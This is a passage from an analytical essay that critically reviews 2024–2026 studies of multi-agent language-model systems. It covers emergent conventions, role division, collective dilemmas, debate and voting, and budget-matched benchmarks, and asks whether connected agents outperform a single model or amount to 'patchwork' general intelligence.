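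On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, it is harder to separate what the agents added from what people supplied. People set up the agents and can tell them what to write about, and a post doesn't show whether the agent's owner asked for it. A striking exchange is therefore weak evidence of emergence unless researchers can also see the agents' instructions.

### A shared name that nobody chose

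In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), populations of 24 agents played a naming game without assigned characters or a story. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, shown in a new order each time. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and a record of its last five turns, but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. All the agents in a population used the same model.

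Each population came to use a single letter, and with three of the four models tested, it did so within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Populations of 200 also agreed, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters. The agents had a reason to match their current partner, but nobody had asked them to agree as a group. This kind of agreement doesn't require a language model. In the classic mathematical version of the game, agents remember names and discard the alternatives after a match, and they converge in much the same way.

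The choice of letter is more surprising. When the only options were Q and M, populations of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though an agent with no history picked it just 50.8 percent of the time. Over 10,000 trials, that is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The populations favoured M because, after two turns, an agent's choices depend on more than its history of matches and mismatches.

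| First two turns | Chooses M next | Chooses Q next if the letters are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | 54.9% | 15.2% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent with no preference would have the same figure in both columns. M has the higher figure in every row, and agents choose it 56.3 percent of the time on their third choice, averaged over all eight histories. Most of the difference comes from agents that failed to match twice. Because an agent that has just matched almost always repeats its letter, each choice of M makes later matches on M more likely, and M's advantage grows until the population agrees.

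A tester could have found the collective bias without running a population by giving a single agent the eight histories in the table, since the table describes the choices of one agent at a time. Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents, which is true if the tester examines only agents with an empty history. In other cases, even that test is enough. For example, when the list includes the letter A, agents strongly prefer it from the first turn, and the population converges on it.

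Populations reached agreement whichever model they used, though different models favoured different letters, and Ashery and colleagues report that their results also held when they varied the prompt. When the researchers added agents that always used the other letter, the share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent of the population with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. The range probably overstates the differences between models, because the Llama 3 test used a larger population and a shorter memory than the others, and because a population gives up a weaker letter more easily than a stronger one.

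Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the experiment can't distinguish the effect of interaction from the effect of what the models learned about the naming game in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally, and that memorised text doesn't easily explain why the collective bias differs between models. The reply is more convincing about the bias than about the agreement, because a description of the naming game might lead a model to expect agreement but would hardly lead it to prefer M after two mismatches. The dispute matters little for premise 4, because the population acquires a custom, and instructing every agent to use M would have produced the same result at once.

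### Different roles without instructions

Dividing up work requires agents to differ, unlike agreeing on a letter, which makes them more alike. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested whether agents would differ without being told to. Seven language models from several companies discussed a fictional project in a group chat, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a three-month deadline. The prompt gave each model only its own nickname and those of the others. The full study covered 208 conversations and 13,786 messages under 12 sets of conditions.

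Two other language models labelled each message for five traits, including leading the group, agreeing and discussing technical design. A label counted only if both models applied it. Each agent's profile recorded how often its messages showed each trait. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the traits in the same proportions. For example, if one agent leads in 40 percent of its messages and agrees in 10 percent, another leads in 10 percent and agrees in 40 percent, and neither shows the other three traits, their similarity is 0.47.

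| Condition | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral nicknames | 0.56 |
| Different models, no list of the others | 0.56 |
| Different models, no nickname for the agent itself | 0.68 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Mixed groups therefore behaved more diversely than copies of one model, but small changes to the prompt could remove most of the difference. El Kandoussi argues that diversity requires both different models and a little information about the group. Some of this information seems dispensable, since removing the list of other agents had no effect, and the increase after removing the agent's own nickname was not statistically significant. Only removing all of the information made the mixed groups as uniform as the copies.

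The study's main evidence that the roles came from interaction is a control in which each model worked alone. In groups, 64.3 percent of messages showed at least one of the five traits, compared with 4.2 percent in isolation. But a model working alone has nobody to lead or agree with, so it is unsurprising that those traits disappeared. The drop in technical discussion, from 39 to 4 percent of messages, is better evidence that a conversation changes what the models write, but it doesn't show that they took on complementary roles. They may have brought different conversational habits, as the pairs in Ko and Geiping's debates did. Testing this would require a separate group of copies for each model, and El Kandoussi used copies only of Llama.

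One agent always failed because its model was no longer available, and the whole group received its error notice. Other agents responded to the failure 13 times in the 21 conversations of the basic condition. They only noted the agent's absence in eight of these responses, took over its work in two and redistributed it in three. El Kandoussi describes this as a degree of built-in fault tolerance, but five useful responses in 21 conversations would be too few to rely on. The study did not measure the quality of the plans, so it can't show that the mixed groups designed a better app than any member would have designed alone.

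### Hundreds of agents in a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all do so. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, examined three such games. In one, each of n players can keep one unit of money or contribute it to a common fund, which the game doubles and divides equally. If c players contribute, each player receives

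2c/n, plus 1 if the player kept its unit

Everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 unit if nobody does. But a player in a group of n gets back only 2/n of its own contribution, which is half a unit when n is 4 and about 0.03 when n is 64. In the second game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows, such as a forest, and can exhaust it by taking too much.

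The players were computer programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in ordinary language and translated them into code, which then played 20 rounds. The models were told to make half of the 9,216 strategies collective-minded and half selfish. Running code instead of querying a language model every turn made large groups practical, but the players couldn't communicate. They learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

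Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and instruction. In each generation, a user compared its payoff with that of another user chosen at random, and copied that user with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, so the probability was 50 percent when the two payoffs were equal and at most 73 percent when the other user did better. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 percent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 percent at the best.

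| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective instruction, groups of 4 | Collective instruction, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably did better because some happened to contain only collective-minded players, who earned high payoffs and attracted imitators. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, a random group of 4 has a 6 percent chance of containing only such players, while a group of 64 has practically none. Varying the strength of imitation changed the figures, but larger groups still carried the greater risk.

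Much of this follows from the payoffs and doesn't depend on any special property of language models, but the choice of model did matter. When the researchers fixed the groups' membership instead of allowing imitation, groups of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the common-fund game, while groups of GPT's came close to the worst possible result. Group size mattered too. Gemini's collective-minded strategies managed the shared resource well in groups of 4 but reached only about half the possible welfare in groups of 64, so a test in a small group can give a wrong idea of how a large one will behave.

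Researchers can still work out the group's behaviour from its parts because each strategy is code. Willis and colleagues recorded how each strategy would respond to all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds. For larger groups, they could run the code. The outcome is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but it gave the groups no new ability. The large groups missed most of the possible gains, and agents able to negotiate might have done better.

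### Why a few agents dominate

In the social dilemmas, every player had the same position. When agents discuss a task, some can gain much more influence than others, even if they are all identical. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on questions, programming, planning and reasoning. All the agents in a group had the same model, prompt and tools. The researchers varied which agents could communicate with each other, from a chain to a fully connected network. They recorded more than 1.5 million steps in which an agent delegated part of a task, revised a claim, contradicted it or merged several claims.

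In large groups, the most active tenth of the agents that took part did up to 24 percentage points more than an equal share of the work, or about a third of the total. Venkatesh and Cui explain this with a rule in which claims that have already received attention attract more of it. If claim i has received xᵢ responses, the chance that the next response goes to it is

P(i) = xᵢ^β / Σ xⱼ^β

β measures how strongly a claim's existing responses attract new ones. Suppose one claim has nine responses and another has one. If β is 0, each has a 50 percent chance of receiving the next response. If β is 1, the first claim's chance is 90 percent, and if β is 2, it is almost 99 percent. Venkatesh and Cui found that claims with more responses were more likely to receive the next one, and that this effect became stronger as groups grew.

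A rule like this can create inequality from luck alone. If two claims start with one response each and β is 1, every possible final split is equally likely, so a very lopsided result is as likely as an even one. The term "intellectual elites" is misleading because the dominant agents had no better model or instructions than the rest. Some may have been early, and others may have been central in the network. A single agent's tendency to respond to popular claims would suggest that some copy would dominate, but its skill wouldn't reveal which one.

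The chains of responses also varied in length. Most were short, but the longest had 1,320 steps. Before practical limits took effect, a chain ten times as long was about 170 times rarer. Venkatesh and Cui claim that the exponent of this relationship stays between 2 and 3 across tasks, networks and models, but their results for individual kinds of step range from 1.82 to 3.07. The evidence for a fixed law is weaker than the evidence for the broad pattern of many short chains and a few very long ones, which appeared in every model family they tested.

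Larger groups were also worse at combining ideas. Short chains in small groups had 21 merging steps for every 100 steps that expanded the discussion, while the longest chains in groups of 512 agents had only 7. Tasks with moderate coordination succeeded most often, while 68 percent of runs with the most intense coordination failed. A difficult task could produce both more disagreement and a wrong answer, so this doesn't prove that too much discussion caused the failures.

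Venkatesh and Cui obtained better evidence by adding a rule that made agents merge existing ideas before producing more, whenever a chain of ideas had expanded too far without being combined. Success rates rose by 2 percent for agents answering questions in a chain and by 12 percent for agents planning in a densely connected group. These are relative increases, so a 12 percent rise would take a success rate from 50 to 56 percent. The gains were largest where merging had been most inadequate, which supports the proposed cause. But the improvement depended on a rule that the designers supplied. The smallest group also had eight agents, so the experiment doesn't establish whether any group could do something that one agent with the same tools could not.

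## Whether the whole does better than its best part

To satisfy premise 4, connected systems must do things that none of their parts can do, and must also outperform a single system with the same tools and amount of computation. Most of the evidence on the second requirement comes from teams of general-purpose language models, often copies of one model, so it is more relevant to dividing work than to combining different specialists.

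Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose reporting the result as a ratio, which they call the collaboration gain:

Γ = team's score / best score of a single agent on the same budget

A ratio above 1 means collaboration helped. The ratio is fair only if the single agent uses its budget well, for example by thinking for longer or voting over several of its own answers.

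### Teams and single agents on six tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest comparisons. Its current version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six tests and five arrangements, in 260 configurations (one model was no longer available for two of the tests). A single agent was the baseline. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results, a decentralised team debated until it agreed, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and direct messages between members. All five used the same prompts and tools, and the single agent could take more steps to make up for working alone.

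| Test | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
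| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8 percent means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. The teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average across all tests and kinds of team.

Records of the agents' actions explain the two extremes. In the financial test, one agent could read news and regulation, another could read company filings and a third could assess operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in sequence tended to cover too few of them. The planning test was made up of short chains of steps, each depending on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent was given the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and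 a third was left with the only necessary work.

The financial result, a collaboration gain of 1.81, is the study's best evidence for premise 4. The ratio would probably be lower against a stronger single agent. Kim and colleagues didn't tune the prompts to each model, and a single agent told to cover news, filings and operations in turn might have scored closer to the multi-agent system.

The budgets were also less equal than the study suggests. It equalised the maximum number of steps and describes the reasoning tokens as matched. Yet hybrid teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents (45.2 against 46.6 percent) and only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about five times as many tokens. The extra tokens make the teams' losses stronger evidence against premise 4 and their gains weaker evidence for it.

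### The 45 percent threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. A good single agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct, while the cost of coordinating stays the same. The figure comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results. On its standardised scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the effect of adding agents is

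0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success rate)

This reaches zero at 0.17, or about 45 percent in ordinary units.

The explanation is plausible, but the exact threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 figure is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same test. The finding that systems do better on tasks where a single agent already does well remains significant after that correction, but it is a different claim. The table also has exceptions, such as a decentralised team that outperformed a single agent already completing 62.9 percent of workplace tasks. The threshold did match the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test in software engineering and command-line work.

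The full equation has an R² of 0.373 on results not used to fit it, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average. The measures of teamwork add little, because an equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reaches 0.360. The full equation is more useful for ranking. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations held back from it, but it predicted success rates poorly on an unfamiliar kind of test. The equation also includes an effect in which coordination hurts performance more as the number of tools rises. This effect was highly significant on four tests but lost its significance when the researchers added the other two.

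### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a job passes through five handovers, each of which goes right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance that it comes out right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If a checker catches and repairs 80 percent of the mistakes, each handover fails only 1 percent of the time, and the chance rises to

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

A poor checker helps much less. If it repairs the same 80 percent of mistakes but also spoils 2 percent of the correct handovers, the result is 86 percent. A checker that is a copy of the agent it checks may miss whatever that agent missed. If it catches only 20 percent of the mistakes, the result is 82 percent.

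Kim and colleagues used the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent agents, whose work nobody checked. It was 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, where the orchestrator checked results before combining them. These factors are not ratios of failure rates, which differed much less. Single agents failed in 53 percent of trials and independent teams in 63 percent, about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The factor had no significant effect on success once the equation included the other measures.

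*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in three groups. Some start with the design, such as unclear roles or agents that repeat finished steps. Others arise between agents, as when one withholds information another needs or ignores what it has been told. The rest involve missing or careless checks, including stopping before the job is done. People who classified the same records agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Only the failures between agents require more than one agent, since a single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a test.

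Adding structure can remove some errors and create others. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the share of cases in which agents forgot a fact they had already established was about 16 to 25 percent for agents working alone and 8.3 percent for centralised teams. But agents in a team can also misread each other's messages or conflict over who does what, which a single agent can't. These errors occurred in 1.8 percent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors are also hard to trace, because an invented fact or a wrong tool call can pass through several rounds before anything visibly fails.

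### When voting helps

Teams can correct mistakes by voting if their members make different mistakes. In the earlier example, three voters who were each right 70 percent of the time reached 78 percent because their mistakes were independent. If they had always given the same answer, they would have stayed at 70 percent. Real models fall somewhere between. Three voters that gave the same answer on half the questions and answered independently on the rest would reach 74 percent, and adding more voters would help only on the questions they answered independently.

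Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested whether combining language models' estimates makes them more accurate, using 960 prompts to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models made eight kinds of estimate, including rough guesses at large quantities and guesses about anonymised financial data. Combining repeated answers from one model reduced the average percentage error, and combining answers from different models reduced it by up to 37 percentage points. The models exchanged no messages, so the improvement came only from combining their answers.

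Mixing different models doesn't always improve a group. If a voter who is right 90 percent of the time joins two who are right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. In a small web-browsing test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model, while decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points. In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), combining Llama 3.1 8B with a model from the Qwen family made the voters' mistakes less alike but raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 points.

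### What messages cannot add

There is also a theoretical limit on what a team can gain by talking. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the correct answer Y, everything available to a single agent C, and the messages that a team writes from that material M. In the notation of mutual information,

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

The messages can't contain more information about the answer than C, the material they came from. A single agent that has C could write the same messages to itself and then answer from them as the team would. The best possible single agent with C therefore does at least as well as the best possible team.

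This limit concerns information and ignores effort. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97. A message naming them adds no information for a reader who already has the number, but it saves the reader from searching. A real model with limited time can therefore benefit from a message that tells it nothing new in the technical sense. The theorem leaves a team four possible sources of advantage:

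- **Different inputs.** Some agents have evidence that the single agent lacks.
- **Tools.** A search engine or a laboratory instrument brings in facts from outside.
- **Extra computation.** The team does more work on the same material.
- **Checking.** Somebody finds mistakes, either by doing more work or by using an outside test.

A designer can also give a single agent the same evidence, tools or computing time. Premise 4 then depends on whether dividing the work among agents makes better use of them.

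Giving agents different information doesn't guarantee that they do better as a team, because they have to share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. A single agent that received all the evidence chose correctly in 92.5 percent of cases, using 777 tokens. The team debated, using about 23,600 tokens, and chose correctly in only 18.2 percent of cases, which is worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned both of its further criteria in only 6 percent of cases.

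The debate did beat a vote among agents that didn't communicate, which was right in 1 percent of cases with nearly the same token budget. But this doesn't show that the content of the messages helped, because agents that received messages from unrelated problems were right in 24.8 percent of cases. Those runs did use about 50 percent more tokens. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might share its evidence better.

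### When splitting a long task pays

The theorem also assumes that a single agent uses everything in its context equally well. Real models often make more mistakes as the context gets longer, so a team can do better by giving each member less to read. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this benefit with the cost of handing over. In their illustrative example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. With c tokens in its context, it gets the next transaction right with probability

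e^−(0.002 + 0.000005c)

The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. In the divided version, a new agent takes over after every five transactions, starting from the instructions and a 300-token summary. Each handover has about a 2 percent chance of ruining the job. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the whole ledger is correct.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | A new agent every five |
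|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

With ten transactions the two versions are almost equal, because the shorter context helps only a little over five transactions and the single handover cancels about half of that benefit. With 100 transactions the single agent has almost no chance of succeeding, though the divided version isn't reliable either.

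Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on a real language model. They first measured how its accuracy fell as the context grew and how much each handover hurt performance. From those measurements they predicted that dividing a task among agents that each do five steps would start to beat using a single agent at about ten steps. The divided version did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested no tasks shorter than 20 steps, so they did not confirm that the advantage begins at about ten.

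A single agent could get much of this benefit by summarising its own work and clearing its context. Anchan and Sen mention existing methods that do this, which also lose detail. The advantage therefore comes from starting afresh and doesn't require different agents.

They also describe a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Meyerson and colleagues divided a run of a million moves into single-step tasks, had agents vote on each move and finished without an error. To have at least a 50% chance of a perfect run, a system can make at most about seven mistakes per ten million moves. Voting can make mistakes this rare because the correct next move follows from a known procedure and each agent sees only what that move requires. In another study that they cite, GPT-5's score on a task with a long context rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when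 a human expert worked out how to divide the task. Six automated team frameworks failed at the same task, and on nearly all the tests they lost to a single model voting among its own answers, often at more than ten times the cost.

Dividing work can also save time without improving the result. If a fraction p of a job can be done in parallel, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits the speed-up from s workers to

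1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

With five workers, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 3.6 times when 90% of the work can be done in parallel, 1.7 times when 50% can, and 1.2 times when 20% can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on 20 programming subtasks, varying the number of dependencies between them. As the law predicts, the teams gained most on the parallel tasks and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. Even on parallel tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed well below the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to it. Speed matters to a business, but finishing the same work sooner isn't a new ability unless the task has a deadline.

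### Debate on an equal budget

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Early studies often compared this with a single agent answering once, which gave the debaters far more computation. Tran and Kiela instead gave a single agent the same fixed number of thinking tokens that each team divided among its members. They tested four models on two collections of questions that required finding several facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a film's director and then the river in that town.

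With 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0 percent and the single agent 29.0 percent, but that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent and debate 38.0. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be an exception at 500 tokens, where debate led by 6.0 points on one collection and 4.4 on the other. But single Gemini agents tended to stop well short of their budget, while teams made several calls and produced more visible reasoning, so the budgets were probably unequal. The study also left prompts and final answers out of the token count, which favours teams because they have more messages to read.

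A study by Choi and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison, because the baseline was part of the debate itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports its results, averaged across 14 combinations of model and test. One agent answering alone scored 67.0 percent, and five agents debating scored 71.5 percent. But a vote on the five agents' initial answers, given before they had read one another's, scored 74.7 percent, so on average the discussion made the group worse. The vote also used less computation than the debate. The debate's collaboration gain is 1.07 against the lone agent and 0.96 against the vote.

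A simple model shows how this can happen. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. The share that are right then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

Suppose that in each round of discussion, a share a of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one, and a share b of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Let a be 20 percent and b be 10 percent. If half the agents start out right, one round raises the share who are right to 55 percent. If 80 percent start out right, one round lowers it to 76 percent, because more agents have a right answer to lose. Repeated rounds move both groups towards a/(a + b), or about 67 percent. A test that confirms correct answers would raise this limit by making b very small.

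In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult exam questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7 percent using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1 percent using about 14,000. The difference is too small to show which method is better, though debate is unlikely to be more than 3.5 points better. Debate had a clearer effect on agreement. The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five agents that did not communicate, so a user who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled far more often by the debate.

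Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, including those by Kim, Tran and Choi and their colleagues, found a similar pattern. In 123 comparisons that also included repeated sampling, teams beat a single model's one quick answer, but they lost that lead in 53 of them when the single model could take several samples. Across 474 comparisons with single models that took several samples or had matched resources, teams were 4.2 points behind on average and failed to get ahead in 74 percent. He notes that six of the nine studies set out as sceptical audits, so these figures don't represent the whole literature. In the tests by Tran and Kiela, the average gap was only 0.7 points, which is closer to a tie than their title suggests. Teams were ahead on average in one of the nine studies, by 2.0 points, but that study compared costs only roughly.

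Anchan and Sen discuss a proof by Tang and colleagues that a team's relative advantage over a single agent grows without limit as tasks get longer. In that proof, several agents attempt every step while the single agent gets one attempt, so the team's budget is many times larger. The proof is therefore compatible with the equal-budget results.

### Composed systems that held the record

Composed systems have nevertheless led some of the hardest public tests. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. In February 2026 a system by the independent developer Johan Land held the top score, 72.9 percent. The system, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried many approaches to each puzzle and combined their results. GPT-5.2 alone had scored about 53 percent, so the composed system clearly beat its main part. But it cost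 about $39 per puzzle, roughly 20 times as much as the model alone, and the scores don't show how well GPT-5.2 would have done with 20 times the budget.

Land lost the lead before the end of the month. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent at about $1 per puzzle, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a more expensive version of an earlier Gemini model, scored 84.6 percent. A newer model could score that high without most of Land's additional machinery. The machinery may still have been useful, because the same methods might also have improved the newer model. A fair test would run the same model with and without the machinery, at the same cost.

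Google's AI co-mathematician followed a similar course. It is a group of AI agents that search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs, and it was built to work alongside mathematicians. In May 2026 it scored 48 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check, which was the highest score at the time. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

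The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, released a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42 percent of problems across all tiers. Some answers marked wrong in May may therefore have been right. But even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and every error had led to a correct answer from the co-mathematician being marked wrong, the system's true score would have been at most about 90 percent. The change of version probably can't explain the whole gap, but it makes the gap's exact size meaningless. The systems also had different purposes. Google designed the co-mathematician for long projects with a human partner, and a test with short, checkable answers measures only part of that work.

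### What counts as a single model

Comparisons like these require identifying a single model, which can be difficult. Google describes Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, so a single reply may combine the results of many attempts. Companies seldom publish how many attempts such a product makes or how it combines them.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies a system as multi-agent if one part of it reads what another part has written. A majority vote among models from three companies doesn't qualify, because a fixed program counts the votes and no model reads another's answer. But a single model that drafts five answers separately and then reads all five to write a sixth counts as multi-agent, even though it has only one set of parameters. The rule is useful for measuring the effect of communication, but it classifies systems differently from premise 4, which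 concerns separately built systems.

Under either definition, Deep Think's 84.6 percent is poor evidence that one uninterrupted line of reasoning is enough. If its parallel attempts contributed much of that score, several lines of reasoning did better than one. But they all came from Gemini, and Google decided how to combine them, so the score doesn't support the idea that connecting separately built systems produces abilities that a single model with the same resources would lack.

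## Whether the added abilities amount to general intelligence

Premise 5 claims that connecting systems adds abilities broad enough to count as general. This is a much stronger claim than that a team of agents can gain one skill, such as analysing company accounts better than one agent does. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make a detailed case for taking seriously the possibility that AGI will first appear as a "patchwork", a network that is generally intelligent although none of its agents is. They offer this as a hypothesis about future networks and don't claim that any present network qualifies.

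### The patchwork argument

The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI systems. A model may answer a doctoral-level science question and then fail at something trivial. Agents also differ in their tools and in their scaffolding, the prompts and programs that guide a model through a task. Scaffolding that suits one field can make an agent worse at others, so two agents built on the same model may have different strengths. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person more than three hours, but this part of the argument is now dated. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A stronger model can still have uneven skills, but it leaves fewer gaps for other agents to fill.

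Cost drives further specialisation. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose it costs 50 cents to process an invoice with the best model and 2 cents with a specialist. A firm with a million invoices saves $480,000 by using the specialist. Such savings explain why a network would contain many specialists, but not why it would be more capable than its best member. If the best model could also have processed the invoices, the specialist lowers the network's costs without adding to what it can do.

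Specialists also need a way to find each other and exchange work, which protocols such as MCP and A2A provide. Connecting 100 applications to 100 tools individually takes 10,000 custom connections, but a common protocol reduces that to 200, one for each application and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, calls the resulting economy of trading agents inevitable, but agents could trade a great deal without becoming more intelligent. Adoption may also be slow, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology.

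A network could become general gradually, by accumulating skills, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. If a job requires ten assignments and one wrong assignment ruins it, an orchestrator that chooses the right agent 80 percent of the time completes 11 percent of such jobs. With the same specialists, it completes 60 percent if it chooses correctly 95 percent of the time, and 90 percent if it chooses correctly 99 percent of the time. A network could therefore plausibly become general suddenly, although counting only finished jobs makes the change look more abrupt than the orchestrator's improvement.

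Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network without an orchestrator, in which agents find and buy skills from one another. The agents might also hire people for narrow or physical tasks. The researchers would still call this network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

### What the financial report shows

Tomašev and colleagues' main example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis, although no single agent in it can.

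This is more than routing, because none of the four agents could finish the report alone. Most of the additional work falls to agent A, which has to work out what the report needs, divide the job and interpret the results. The others supply a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code. If a designer gave A those three tools, it could probably write the report itself. The only reason it couldn't before is that the designer had given the tools to the other agents.

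Dividing the work might still produce a better report, as it did in the financial test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. But premise 5 requires gains across most kinds of intellectual work, and the financial test was the only one of the study's six tests to show a large gain.

### Services, collectives and swarms

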